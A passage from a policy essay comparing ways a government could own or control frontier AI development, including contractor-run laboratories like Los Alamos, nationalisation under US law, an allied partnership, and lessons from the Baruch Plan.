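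The arrangement has two features that would be useful for AI. First, because the scientists are not civil servants, the laboratory can pay them more than federal salary limits would allow, though still much less than AI companies pay. Second, each laboratory's director must report every year on whether the weapons it is responsible for are safe and reliable, and the president receives the report unaltered. An AI laboratory with the same duty would have to tell the government about a defect that only its own engineers had noticed.

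The third feature is competition. The government founded Livermore in 1952 partly because it thought Los Alamos needed a rival, and the two have designed competing weapons and checked each other's work ever since. A state can therefore own everything and still have more than one group of experts. Two AI laboratories would cost nearly twice as much as one, but they would be less likely to miss a fault.

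Contractors can still be hard to supervise. In 2000 Los Alamos lost two hard drives containing nuclear weapons secrets, and the drives later turned up behind a photocopier. After this and other failures, the Energy Department announced in 2003 that the University of California, which had run the laboratory since 1943, would have to compete for the contract. A new partnership that included the university won. The government could change the laboratory's management, but it apparently had few alternatives.

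An AI version would need three things in particular.

Livermore's El Capitan, one of the most powerful supercomputers in the world, cost about $600 million and contains roughly 44,500 processors. By 2025 Elon Musk's xAI already had around 200,000 AI chips at its Memphis site. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) estimates that building the computers for a model usually costs about ten times as much as the training run. If a run costs $5 billion to $10 billion, as Amodei forecast, a laboratory would need $50 billion to $100 billion of computers, whereas Los Alamos spends about $5 billion a year in total.

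*Staff.* The laboratory would need several hundred people who know how to train a frontier model, and most of them would need security clearances. Belfield says people used to working at an AI company would have to answer investigators' questions about their finances, drug use and sex lives. They would work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, and might need permission to attend a conference abroad. He expects such rules to make hiring harder and research slower. AI companies will probably have to accept some of them anyway, because in 2024 none of them could reliably keep out a criminal gang, let alone a foreign state.

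AI companies improve their models with feedback from millions of users. A secret laboratory could collect or license text for training, but it would have far fewer users to learn from. But it could also train on satellite images, intercepted messages and weapons data that companies are not allowed to see. Access to this data might matter more for some military tasks than having a frontier model.

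The state would hold all five rights over any model the laboratory trained. A cheaper option would be to adapt another developer's weights using the classified data. The nuclear laboratories have already moved some way towards this. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from all three laboratories. The government has custody of that copy but still relies on OpenAI for a better one.

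### Taking over a whole company

Governments can also tighten their control over companies without buying them, an approach known as soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review predicts that this will happen in the United States in three stages. Officials would first demand information about new models, then attach conditions to training and release, and finally tie the companies into defence work through secret projects and priority access to chips and power. The government would seriously consider taking ownership only if that failed or in a crisis. The Review lists four things that could push Washington that far: a model with alarming abilities, a major advance that officials learned about too late, heavy military dependence, or a Chinese breakthrough.

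Two rules of American law would constrain a full government takeover. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts normally set at the property's market value. The president also needs legal authority to take the property.

The first rule makes nationalisation extremely expensive. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Sanders's office valued half of the large AI companies at $7 trillion, which implies about $14 trillion for all of them, or two years of federal spending. That total includes the AI businesses of companies such as Google, and buying one developer would cost much less. The price would also fall if the market crashed, but if a government drove it down with threats before buying, the owners would probably sue for the difference.

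A government might try to save money by taking only a copy of the weights. The company would keep the original and could continue selling it, so its loss would be hard to measure. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and developers of closed models treat their weights as trade secrets. xAI has already argued that a much smaller demand, a California law requiring companies to describe their training data, took its property without payment. In March a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that it threatened any trade secret, and the company appealed, according to Lawfare.

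The second rule comes from the steel case of 1952. During the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep them running. He cited his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in 1947. The strike went ahead and lasted more than seven weeks.

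The ruling doesn't protect companies from a takeover authorized by Congress, because most of the justices objected to the president acting alone, not to the government taking over private factories. It also does little to prevent deals that companies agree to. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure with the government's stake in Intel, which the company agreed to. But a company may not be agreeing freely if the president has just threatened it.

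The US government has lawfully taken over an entire industry before. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the railways, using a power Congress had granted the year before. The owners kept their property and received rent based on their average income over three earlier years. The government ran the trains for 26 months, reduced the wartime congestion and lost more than $1 billion. Renting an AI company would be far cheaper than buying one. But most railway managers and engineers stayed at work under federal control, and it's much less certain that AI researchers would.

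The Cairo Review quotes a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Review describes this as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right, because a phrase in a draft bill gives nobody the power to seize anything. If Congress did pass a nationalisation law and paid the owners, the state would gain all five rights over existing models, which no new laboratory could offer. How well it could use the right to alter them would depend on which staff stayed.

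### Sharing ownership with allies

Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and the main AI and chip companies. He would include Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The members would share the cost of one very large computing cluster and train frontier models on it. Belfield thinks that by 2030 a leading model could need tens of millions of chips, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars.

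The plan has five stages:

1. The governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. The project trains one frontier model, with thorough safety tests, and gives the members access.
3. If that goes well, the members pay for a larger cluster.
4. Remaining private and national projects join, and chipmakers sell their best chips first, or only, to the partnership.
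5. The partnership makes agreements with rival powers, which could check some of what it does.

His model is the F-35 fighter programme. One American company leads the work, allies pay for part of it, and those who pay more get more of the technology and earlier deliveries. He estimates the initial cost at $400 billion, though most of that is for buying the jets, not designing them. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

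Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. He puts it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to a debate. His best argument is that a president would find it harder to misuse AI secretly if several other governments had to know what the project was doing.

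That protection may be weak, because the allies would have no vote. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions and to notify or consult the others, who could complain or leave. The machines would be in the United States, and American agencies would guard them. Ownership would be shared, but use authority and release authority would stay mostly in Washington. Belfield also describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. These chips would give the allies a veto, which is probably why an American president would refuse them.

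The allies also have reason to worry that America would take their contributions and shut them out. Britain gave its early atomic research and many of its scientists to the Manhattan Project. In 1946 the Atomic Energy Act ended the exchange of bomb secrets, and Britain had to build its own bomb. The Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026 gave the allies another reason to worry. Belfield answers that America needs the allies' chips and chipmaking machines. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on America for their defence, so he doubts they would use that leverage.

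### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The most ambitious attempt at shared ownership would have included America's rivals. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, later the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. No country would be allowed to run such plants itself, so countries would not have to trust one another's promises.

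Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added a condition that the Soviet Union could not use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules. America would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first. By the end of the year the negotiations had failed.

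In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The two sides wanted very different things from an agreement, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946, American officials had lost whatever hope they had in the idea. Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan.

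But Zaidi and Dafoe don't conclude that such schemes are hopeless. Within a year of Hiroshima, a proposal to give up the world's only atomic weapons became official American policy. It had support from people who would normally have called it naive, though some of that support was cynical or short-lived. They warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

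An AI agreement would be harder than a nuclear one, partly because companies own most of the technology. Inspectors can also detect a uranium plant or a bomb test more easily than a training run. Leaders fear AI less because nobody has seen it destroy a city. And a country that can survive an attack and strike back gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

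Belfield avoids the Baruch Plan's main problem by leaving China out. He thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable. But the last stage of his proposal still needs an agreement with rivals, who by then would have spent years watching the United States and its allies buy up the world's best chips.

### Comparing the forms

The times and costs below are rough, and they assume that the government wants models close to the frontier.

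| Form | Rights the state gains | Speed | Cost | Dependence left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Part of the ownership, and nothing else | Weeks, once the law allows it | Nothing if companies give the shares; $8.9 billion for Intel | All of it |
| Golden share | A veto over listed decisions, possibly including release | Weeks or months | Little money, but companies want something in return | Nearly all of it |
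| Public developer | All five, over its own models | Several years | Tens of billions of dollars to start, then a new model every year or so | Chips, and private models until it catches up |
| Contractor-run laboratory | All five, over its own models | Several years | About the same, plus the contractor's fee | Chips, the contractor and its staff |
| Full nationalisation | All five, over existing models too | Months or years, with a new law and lawsuits | Up to $852 billion for OpenAI at its March value | Chips, and researchers who can leave |
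| Allied partnership | Shared ownership; America keeps most of the other rights | Many years | Hundreds of billions of dollars, split among members | America on allied chip suppliers; allies on America |

Most of these options are too slow for a dispute like the one over Claude. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic in about seven months, and a new public laboratory might not have chosen a site by then. Public ownership makes more sense as protection in case every good supplier refuses or only one is left. A government would have to start paying for it well before it knew whether either would happen.

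Every form in the table except the allied partnership also leaves America buying its best chips from a foreign company it has no share in. The Intel stake was supposed to reduce that dependence by helping an American company make advanced chips at home.
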